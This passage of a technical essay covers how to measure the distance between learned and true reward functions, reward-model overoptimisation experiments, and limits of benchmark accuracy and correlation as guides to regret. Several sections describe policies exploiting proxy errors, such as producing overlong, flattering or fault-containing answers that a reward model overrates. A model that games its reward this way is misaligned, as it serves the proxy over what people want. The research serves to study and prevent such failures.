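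The distance is then d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where m can again be based on any norm. The rewards R and 100R now have a distance of 0. If both norms are Euclidean, 0.001R and −0.001R have a distance of 2, the largest possible.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has two properties. The first, soundness, means that a small distance guarantees a small regret. There is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

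J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left-hand side is the true reward lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward, so the bound expresses the loss as a share of that gap. If U times the distance is 0.1, a switch that increases the learned reward can lose at most 10% of the gap in true reward.

Completeness, the reverse property, requires a positive constant L such that some switch of this kind loses at least L times the distance, again as a share of the range. A large distance therefore means that the learned reward could cause a substantial loss. If a distance has both properties, it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

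EPIC has neither property. It bounds the value lost by optimizing the wrong reward relative to the size of the rewards, not the range of policy values. Shaping with a potential of 1,000 can make individual rewards very large even if the best policy is worth only 1 point more than the worst. Even the worst policy would then satisfy a bound that scales with the size of the rewards. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.

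Geometry helps explain why STARC works. Each policy can be represented by how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. Its value is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in the space of policies, along which value increases. The important quantity is the angle between the directions of the true and learned rewards, and every STARC distance is equivalent to this angle up to constant factors.

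This leads to the uniqueness result. If two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, there are positive constants ℓ and u such that, for all pairs of rewards,

ℓ · d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ u · d₁.

Mathematicians call such distances bilipschitz equivalent. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions.

### Testing the distances

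To test the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, using 223 combinations of canonicalisation, normalisation and distance. For each combination, they calculated the correlation between distance and regret.

| Method, with the L2 norm throughout | Correlation with regret |
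|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC | 0.856 |

STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 otherwise identical combinations. The norm also mattered. STARC's correlation rose to 0.873 with the L1 norm, while one pair of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052. The experiment measured only the regret of optimal policies, whereas the theorems concern the worst switch between any two policies. The rewards were also random, while a reward model trained on human choices probably makes systematic errors.

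Another test used Reacher, a simulated robotic arm that has to touch a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so the researchers had to estimate distances from samples. They compared the true reward with four others, again using the L2 norm.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
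| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with the sign reversed | 1.71 |

The estimates put the rewards in the right order but are far from the real distances. The shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the true one does, so its real distance is 0, but its estimate is 0.90. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the method adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase the estimate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the reversed reward is below its real distance of 2. Noise seems to pull estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. An estimated distance of 0.9 could therefore mean that a learned reward is perfect or that it has real faults.

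*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used EPIC to evaluate systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code and revises them after seeing the resulting behaviour. On ten simulated tasks for a robotic arm, three of the four systems produced rewards at an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the rewards the systems wrote, distance did not predict how well the trained policies performed. Its rank correlation with benchmark score was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on a second set. This doesn't contradict the bound on regret, because the arm tasks were scored by the share of successful attempts, not by the total benchmark reward, and a robot can learn to complete a task such as opening a drawer from a reward that differs a lot from the benchmark's.

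### When most transitions are missing

All these calculations average over transitions, but real data may contain few transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 by 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 possible combinations of starting square and destination. An agent that can move only to neighbouring squares makes fewer than 400 different transitions. The usual way of estimating EPIC divides by the expected number of transitions rather than the number in the data, so missing transitions distort the averages and shaping no longer cancels out.

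They demonstrated this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition, to which they added random shaping. Canonicalisation should remove the shaping and give the same result every time. Over 1,000 runs with complete data, the results had a standard deviation of 0. With about a third of the transitions missing, the standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36, several times the size of the original reward.

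Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), extends the canonicalisation formula to eight terms:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s′ and s, and S₅ and S₆ are states that follow S₁ and S₂. S₃ and S₄ are the starting states and next states in the whole sample. The first six terms use only transitions of a kind that the agent makes, so the data are likely to contain them. The last two are needed to cancel the remaining shaping, and the formula is built so that the data usually contain at least some of their transitions. SRRD then measures the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. In tests ranging from grid worlds to the video game StarCraft II, SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising that two rewards came from the same agent.

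Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the methods they built on because calculating V can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which these distances are supposed to avoid. The objection is weaker if many comparisons use the same reference policy. Estimating V also doesn't require searching for a better policy, since the reference policy is fixed.

### A worked example with three answers

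When a chatbot gives a single answer, there are no later states, so canonicalisation only has to remove a constant for each prompt. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a similar simplification for rewards that depend only on the state, where EPIC becomes a function of the correlation between the raw scores. This makes it easy to compare the distances with pairwise accuracy.

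In the earlier example, a prompt has three answers. The first is useless and has a true score of 0, the second is slightly better and has a score of 1, and the third is excellent and has a score of 10.

| Answer | True score | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Excellent | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Model C orders all three pairs correctly, but it scores the second answer almost as high as the excellent one. Model D puts the two poor answers in the wrong order but correctly scores both far below the excellent one.

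| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| True reward lost by choosing the top answer | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the true scores | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| EPIC distance | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Worst-case regret over mixed policies (out of 10) | 8 | 1.9 |

The worst case for C is a switch from a policy that gives the excellent answer 90% of the time and the useless one 10% of the time to a policy that always gives the second answer. Both policies are worth 9 under C, so optimizing C would not rule out the switch, but the true value falls by 8 points, from 9 to 1. The worst case for D is a switch from a policy that gives the second answer 90% of the time and the excellent one 10% of the time to a policy that always gives the useless answer. Both are worth 1 under D, but the true value falls from 1.9 to 0.

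The same trade-off arises for policies that never act at random. Suppose each of ten prompts has answers with these scores. One policy gives an excellent answer to nine prompts and a useless one to the tenth, and another gives the slightly better answer to all ten. Both policies have the same average score under C, although the first is far better.

If a developer only chooses between single answers to one prompt, C is the better model because it never leads to the wrong choice, whereas D loses 1 point whenever the excellent answer is unavailable. Which model is closer therefore depends on the choices the reward model is used to guide. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures of closeness by strictness, from matching only the best action to matching the full structure of the rewards. C and D tie on the least strict measure because both rank the excellent answer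 first.

Measures based on rankings can also detect C's error if they include the right comparisons. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which uses a version of Kendall's τ to compare a reward function's ranking with a person's. The rankings can include distributions over outcomes as well as single outcomes. If the three answers are the only items, C scores a perfect 1 and D scores 0.33. A coin flip between the useless and the excellent answer has a true value of 5, compared with 1 for the second answer. If the coin flip is added to the items, D correctly ranks it above the second answer, by 5.5 to 0, but C ranks it below, by 5 to 9.

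The example takes the sizes of the true scores as given. How much of this information preference data can supply is a separate problem.

### Why equivalent distances can rank models differently

Despite the uniqueness result, two STARC distances can rank the same two reward models differently by closeness to the true reward. This is because the distances can differ by any factor between ℓ and u, and the factor can vary from model to model. The ranking is certain to be the same only if one model is more than u/ℓ times as far from the true reward as the other.

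Suppose a prompt has six answers with true scores of 0, 2, 100, 103, 200 and 202. Model E swaps the scores of the first two answers and of the last two. Model F swaps only the middle two. Both models contain the same six numbers as the true scores, so canonicalisation and normalisation change all three sets in the same way. Which model is closer to the true scores therefore depends only on how we measure the remaining differences.

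| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences (L1) | 8 | 6 |
| Largest difference (max norm) | 2 | 3 |
| Worst-case regret (out of 202) | 4.0 | 5.9 |

F is closer under the L1 norm, but E is closer under the max norm. Both norms give valid STARC distances, with the same guarantees of soundness and completeness. With six answers, the L1 norm is between one and six times the max norm, so either ranking is consistent with the uniqueness result. With N answers, the factor can be as large as N, so many more such reversals are possible when there are thousands of answers.

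The rankings can differ even when one model is much more dangerous than the other. For C and D, we canonicalise by subtracting the score of the useless answer, then divide by the range of 10. C then differs from the true reward by 0.8 on the second answer and 0 on the third, while D differs by 0.2 and 0.1. If we give the third answer seven times the weight of the second, C's distance is 0.8 and D's is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. This weighted measure is also a valid STARC distance, and it places C closer to the true reward even though C's worst-case regret is four times D's. The guarantees still hold because the constants U and L account for the weights.

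The experiment by Skalse and colleagues shows a milder form of the same effect, since the correlation with regret depended on the norm. They say their results do not settle which version works best. A developer who wants a ranking by worst-case regret can calculate it directly in small examples like these. For larger problems, the developer has to choose the norm and weights based on the intended use, as with the test pairs.

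## Does a closer reward model lead to better behaviour?

Pairwise accuracy and similar measures evaluate a reward model on existing answers. Developers then use the model to find new answers that score higher. It takes both mathematics and experiments to determine whether a model that is closer to human preferences on the existing answers also leads to better new ones.

### How optimisation leaves the test data

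Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a fault, such as an invented quotation, that makes the reward model score it above every sound answer. About 0.2% of random pairs include a faulty answer, so this mistake lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, a drop that would be hard to detect with a test set of 1,000 pairs. But if the model has to pick the best of N answers, it picks a faulty one whenever there is one among them. That happens 1.6% of the time with 16 answers and 63% with 1,000.

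Training a policy has a similar effect. Each update makes high-scoring answers more probable, so answers that were rare in the original data can become common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy then moves to lengths at which longer answers are no longer better. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments, even when people would have preferred a short one.

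Researchers usually use KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, they calculate it as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

### When low error guarantees low regret

A simple case shows what a low average error can and cannot guarantee. Take one prompt with a finite number of possible answers, whose true rewards r* lie between 0 and 1. Let D(y) be the share of the data that consists of answer y. The reward model's average error on the data is

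ε = Σ D(y) · |r(y) − r*(y)|.

If every answer makes up at least a share m of the data, the errors on all the answers add up to at most ε/m. If a developer picks the answer with the highest learned score and it is not the best one, the model must have overrated the chosen answer, underrated the best one, or both. These errors must add up to at least the true difference between the two answers, so this difference, the regret, is at most ε/m.

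If the data consists of ten equally common answers, an average error of 0.01 limits the regret to 0.1. With a million, the same guarantee requires an average error of one ten-millionth.

The guarantee fails if we fix the error first and let the data vary. Suppose a useless answer, with a true reward of 0, makes up 0.5% of the data. A reward model could score it 1.01 and score every other answer exactly right. Its average error would be about 0.005, but the developer would pick the useless answer and might lose a full point of reward. The same can happen with any smaller error if the useless answer is rarer.

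Collecting the data differently may not help. If there are 1,000 useless answers, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, however the developer collects it. So for any data set, a reward model with an average error of about 0.001 can still lead to the maximum regret.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of these results for Markov decision processes in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If the data distribution covers every state and action, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow high regret because they rarely include what some bad policy would do. Similar problems remain when training penalizes drifting from the starting policy.

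A bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the reward model's error on its training data from the distance the policy has moved. It gives each training answer a weight w, the policy's probability of producing that answer divided by the answer's share of the training data. By a standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz), the average error on the policy's answers is then at most

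√E[w²] · √E[(r − r*)²],

where both averages are over the training data. If the policy always gives an answer that makes up one in 10,000 of the training data, √E[w²] is 100, so a typical training error of 0.01 could become an error of 1. If the answer never occurs in the training data, there is no bound at all.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related bound on regret for training with a drift penalty. One factor in the bound is the error on the sampled answers, which more labels reduce. The other depends on how well the samples cover the relevant policies, and it can still be arbitrarily large. The paper's method therefore chooses answers to label that keep this coverage factor small.

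### The overoptimisation experiment of 2022

These results show what could go wrong, but not how often or how soon. Developers had often seen policies get worse as their learned reward rose, but measuring the effect with human judges would have required very many labels. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the judges with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. On the rest, they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised answers against each proxy.

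The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, the curves followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement ends. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

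Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much new data improved the proxies, but repeating the same data four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

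Gao and colleagues also tested whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. They found only weak evidence that this is true. If it is, closeness on ordinary data would be a good guide to later behaviour.

Random noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average then has an expected gold score only 1 point above average, because noise accounts for the other point. Such noise slows improvement in the gold score but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike the training data, on which the proxy's errors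 are no longer random.

The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it limits what the results show about people. Its labels were perfectly consistent, and it had the same basic design as the proxies. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### What later work changed

Some newer methods, known as direct alignment, train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

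The 2022 experiment gave no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

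σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula reflects how slowly the best of many random draws improves as the number of draws grows. Among n independent normal draws, the largest is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data cannot identify an answer better than the best of those. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit on the gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

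Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of answers, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The evidence that the peak grows slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root, although the tests did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

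The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas real reward models generalise to similar answers. The good fit suggests that this simplification matters little here. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected sampled answers instead of training a policy. They list tests with policy training and human preferences as future work.

### How well accuracy predicts regret

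*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For every pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible gain it delivered. This share is the improvement in gold score from optimising the proxy, divided by the improvement from optimising the gold model.

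They used best-of-N sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a drift penalty.

| Correlation between accuracy and policy result | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Higher accuracy usually meant a better result, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation under best-of-N and 41% under PPO (the squares of the Pearson coefficients). Wen and colleagues also checked where the most accurate proxy's policy ranked among the nine. The average of one divided by its rank was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. This figure would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

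Wen and colleagues call these correlations weak, which seems harsh for a coefficient of 0.75. However, random label flips may make prediction easier than it is in practice. Two commercial reward models could be equally accurate but have different systematic faults. For example, one might score long answers too highly, and the other flattering ones.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicted results depended on the answers used to test it. The quality of those answers mattered more than whether they came from the model being trained, and using only that model's answers did not consistently help. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, while for PPO, which pushes the policy further towards high scores, comparisons between very good and middling answers were the most informative.

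Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This makes sense for best-of-N, since the scale of the scores doesn't affect which answer it picks.

Accuracy also did not predict whether overoptimisation would occur. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as optimisation continued. With another, it fell noticeably for almost every proxy, including some that were about as accurate as those in the first case.

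### Why an accurate model can teach slowly

A policy learns from differences between the scores of the answers it produces. If a reward model gives these answers nearly equal scores, the policy has little to learn from, even if the model ranks them perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect using the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own answers.

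Suppose a policy gives answers A and B about half the time each and answer C about one time in a million. The true rewards are 0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C.

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | True reward | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | about 50% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | one in a million | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Model G ranks all three pairs correctly, while H gets B and C the wrong way round. Both models' scores span the full range from 0 to 1, but the gap between A and B, the only answers the policy produces regularly, is 100 times as large under H. With a standard policy-gradient method, the policy therefore starts shifting from A to B about 100 times as fast under H. Completing this shift raises the average true reward from 0.45 to 0.9, about 82% of the possible improvement. G could eventually lead to the slightly better answer C, but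 the policy almost never produces C and so can hardly learn from it.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(average variance of the scores)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the learned one. It holds for ordinary language models, though it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

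Another theorem covers simplified policies that adjust the probability of each complete answer separately. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly when used for training, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it much faster. This can happen because accuracy gives all pairs of answers equal weight, so a model can rank most pairs wrongly and still give a clearly higher reward to one good answer that the policy often produces.

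The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If another policy gave C half the time, G would separate that policy's answers well. Razin and colleagues prove that different reward models can work best for different starting policies, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for every policy. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores varied more.

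This result concerns the speed of training, so it matters most when a developer can do only a limited amount of it. It doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead.

### Benchmark scores and the origin of the model

Malik and colleagues checked whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict results in actual use. For best-of-N sampling, they had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer to each prompt. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks.

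Each of 17 reward models was used to train the same starting policy with PPO. The policy began with an average score of 54.1 over nine tests. A version that Ai2 had trained directly on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level as this version, so a higher benchmark score within that range made little difference. Very weak reward models gave worse results.

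The exceptions were reward models built on a different version of the language model. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same base model but are trained differently afterwards. When Malik and colleagues used reward models built on Llama Instruct to train the Tulu policy, the results dropped sharply, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. Changing the drift penalty did not close the gap. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts.

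One possible explanation, from Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. Another is that the policy's answers are less like those the reward model can judge well. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only 17 reward models and one starting policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

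### How much regret a correlation allows

A correlation of 0.87 seems to support choosing a reward model by its benchmark score, and *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* by Michele Viola analyses how much someone could lose by choosing this way. The analysis covers any evaluator that stands in for real outcomes, such as a benchmark that ranks reward models or a reward model that ranks answers. The evaluator scores K candidates on each of T tasks, and someone picks the highest-scoring candidate for each task. The guarantee of a correlation is the largest average regret that any evaluator with at least that correlation could cause.

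The main bound comes from adding up squared errors. Suppose the real outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and on each task the evaluator picks a candidate that is worse than the best by g. The way to make this mistake with the least squared error is to score both candidates at the midpoint of their real outcomes, which creates a tie that Viola counts against the evaluator. Each score is then off by g/2, so the two squared errors add up to g²/2 per task, or Tg²/2 over T tasks.

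A correlation of r limits the total squared error. After the best linear rescaling of the scores, it equals a share 1 − r² of the total variation in the outcomes. Since there are KT outcomes between 0 and 1, that variation is at most KT/4. Therefore

Tg²/2 ≤ (1 − r²) · KT/4, so g ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2).

More candidates weaken the guarantee because each one can add to the total variation, which raises the permitted error. A wrong choice still requires errors on only two of them. With five candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the bound on regret is 0.69. A more exact calculation gives a worst case between 0.55 and 0.62, more than half of the range. Limiting regret to 0.05 with five candidates, whatever the outcomes, requires a correlation above about 0.9995.

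Beyond a certain number of candidates, a correlation no longer rules out even the largest possible regret, and Viola calls it vacuous. It can guarantee something only if

1 − r² < 2.92/K.

For RewardBench 2, the candidates are the 113 reward models and the outcomes are their best-of-N results. With r = 0.87, the left-hand side is 0.243, while 2.92/113 is only 0.026. A guarantee for 113 candidates would require a correlation of about 0.987, and 0.87 is too low to guarantee anything even for 12.

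As an extreme example, suppose 57 of the 113 reward models lead to perfect results and 56 to useless ones. A benchmark scores them all correctly except for one useless model, which it places just above the perfect ones. The correlation between scores and results is still about 0.98, because 112 of the 113 scores are right, but a developer who picks the top-scoring model gets a useless one.

Pairwise accuracy has a similar weakness. Thirty-two answers form 496 pairs, and a reward model that swaps only the best two gets just one pair wrong. If the best answer is correct and all the others are nearly worthless, a reward model with 99.8% accuracy could still give its highest score to a nearly worthless answer.

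### The best-of-32 audit

Viola also applied these guarantees to reward models that choose between answers, using the correctness questions from the PPE benchmark. These questions come in five sets of about 500, on subjects including mathematics, programming and science, and each question has 32 sampled answers. Fourteen scorers, one of which used only the answer's length, each picked an answer to every question, giving 70 combinations of scorer and question set.

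With 32 candidates, a correlation must exceed about 0.954 to guarantee regret below its maximum of 1. The highest of the 70 correlations in the audit was 0.473, so none gave such a guarantee. Taking into account which answers were correct hardly helped. Only one of the measures tested guaranteed regret below 1, and only for one reward model on one question set, where the bound was 0.992.

Actual performance was sometimes poor too. Viola compared each scorer with a rule that always returns the sample in the same position, such as the seventh, using whichever position turned out best. The positions carry no information, so this rule is random guessing with a slight advantage from hindsight. The scorers did worse than the rule in 30 of the 70 combinations.

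### Worst cases and typical cases

A benchmark may still be useful for choosing a reward model even if its guarantee is vacuous, because the guarantee describes the worst case, not the typical one. It allows for every possible set of scores with a given correlation, including many that no real evaluator would produce, as Viola acknowledges. In simulations with random errors on nine published tables of outcomes, the guarantee based on correlation was 31 to 180 times the expected regret, and the ratio was highest when the errors were smallest.

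The audit supports this reply, because some measures tracked realised regret quite well. For each question set, Viola ranked the scorers by a measure of agreement and by realised regret, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. The median τ over the five sets was 0.86 for pairwise accuracy and 0.64 for the correlation. Ignoring ties, pairwise accuracy put about 93% of pairs of scorers in the right order, and the correlation about 82%.

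The correlation probably did worse because it combined all the questions. A scorer can raise it by recognising which questions are easy, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. When Viola calculated the correlation separately for each question and averaged the results, τ rose to 0.82, although this comparison was not planned in advance.

These results concern mild optimisation. Choosing the best of 32 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.5, compared with 10 in the largest best-of-N test by Gao and colleagues. The 32 answers also come from a policy that has not adapted to the reward model. During training, the policy changes in response to the scores and becomes more likely to produce answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model's typical regret on a fixed set of answers may therefore be much lower than its regret after long training.

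## How can closeness be estimated when the true preferences are hidden?

Experimenters who use a gold reward model can calculate regret exactly because they chose the true reward themselves. They can't do this with real people, whose true preferences are hidden. Larry Laudan and other philosophers raised the same problem for scientific theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recasts it as a dilemma: if we can find out the truth, we don't need a measure of closeness to it, and if we can't, we can't find out how close a theory is.

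Collecting more labels, even reliable ones, does not always bring a reward model closer to human preferences. Each reliable label shows how people rank one pair of answers, but a true statement can move a false belief further from the truth. Suppose people rank three answers a > b > c, and a developer has wrongly narrowed the options down to a > c > b and b > c > a, which have Kendall distances of 1 and 2 from the true ranking. The developer then learns, correctly, that people prefer b to c. This rules out a > c > b and leaves only b > c > a, the worse ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets learns that there are more than 7, and concludes that there are 100.

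### Averaging over the possible truths

A better reply is that we often estimate quantities we can't observe. Nobody can see a coin's chance of landing heads, but a run of tosses supports a good estimate. Niiniluoto proposed in 1977 that we estimate closeness to the truth in a similar way. We measure how close a theory would be to each possible truth, then average the results, weighted by how probable the evidence makes each possibility. For a ranking R and possible true rankings T, the expected distance is

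E[d(R)] = Σ P(T | evidence) · d(R, T).

Suppose a developer thinks that the true ranking is a > b > c with probability 0.40, a > c > b with probability 0.35 and c > b > a with probability 0.25. These probabilities describe uncertainty about a single ranking, not how a population is divided. The ranking a > b > c differs from a > c > b on one pair and from c > b > a on three, so its expected Kendall distance from the true ranking is 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.10. The expected distance for a > c > b is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.90.

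| Ranking | Probability of being true | Expected Kendall distance | Expected number of answers in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > c > b | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| a > b > c | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| c > a > b | 0 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| b > a > c | 0 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| c > b > a | 0.25 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| b > c > a | 0 | 2.10 | 2.40 |

The most likely ranking therefore does not have the smallest expected distance, because it puts b above c, while the other two possibilities, with a combined probability of 60%, both put c above b. Even c > a > b has a smaller expected distance than c > b > a, although the developer knows that the first is false and that the second has a 25% chance of being exactly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* makes the same point with the claim "there are 7 planets", which we know is false but also very close to the truth.

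The last column of the table shows that the result depends on the measure. If we count answers in the wrong place instead of pairs in the wrong order, a > b > c has the smallest expected distance. Averaging over possible true preferences accounts for uncertainty about them, but the developer still has to choose what counts as an error.

Expected distance can also show which label to collect next. A reliable label for a and b would reduce the smallest expected distance from 0.90 to 0.35 on average, because b > a would settle the whole ranking and a > b would leave only the order of b and c open. A reliable label for b and c would reduce it only to 0.50 on average, even though that pair is the most uncertain, at 60 to 40. According to a theorem of Ramsey and Good, free information never lowers the expected value of a choice made after receiving it. The theorem concerns the average over everything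 the developer might have learned, so it is compatible with the example above, in which a true label happened to make things worse.

These estimates depend on the probabilities the developer assigns. If the true ranking is b > a > c, which the developer considered impossible, the actual distance of a > c > b is 2, not the estimated 0.90, and a > b > c would have been the better choice. The encyclopedia describes a simple setting in which expected closeness approaches actual closeness as evidence accumulates, provided that every kind of thing that exists eventually appears in the evidence. Preference data may not meet this condition, since a policy can learn to produce kinds of answers that no annotator has seen.

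### Do good probability scores reward closeness?

Since expected distance requires good probabilities, we need a way to score them. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting probabilities other than their own. Log loss is proper, and so is the Brier score, which squares the difference between a probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).

Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that proper scores conflict with closeness to the truth. He starts from a principle he calls Proximity, under which people who divide their belief among several possibilities should not become less accurate by moving all of it to the one closest to the truth.

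Suppose the weather is hot and rainy. Anna is certain that it is hot and dry, while Ben gives a 50% chance each to "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Each of these possibilities contains one error, so by Proximity Anna is at least as accurate as Ben. But the Brier score, applied to "hot" and "rainy", gives Anna penalties of 0 and 1, for a total of 1. Ben gives each statement 50%, so he gets a penalty of 0.25 on each, for a total of 0.5.

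Scoring more statements doesn't solve the problem. Two features with two values each allow 15 statements about the weather, excluding contradictions. Anna's penalties over all 15 add up to 8. Someone who spreads belief evenly over all three wrong kinds of weather, including "cold and dry", gets a total of only 5.3.

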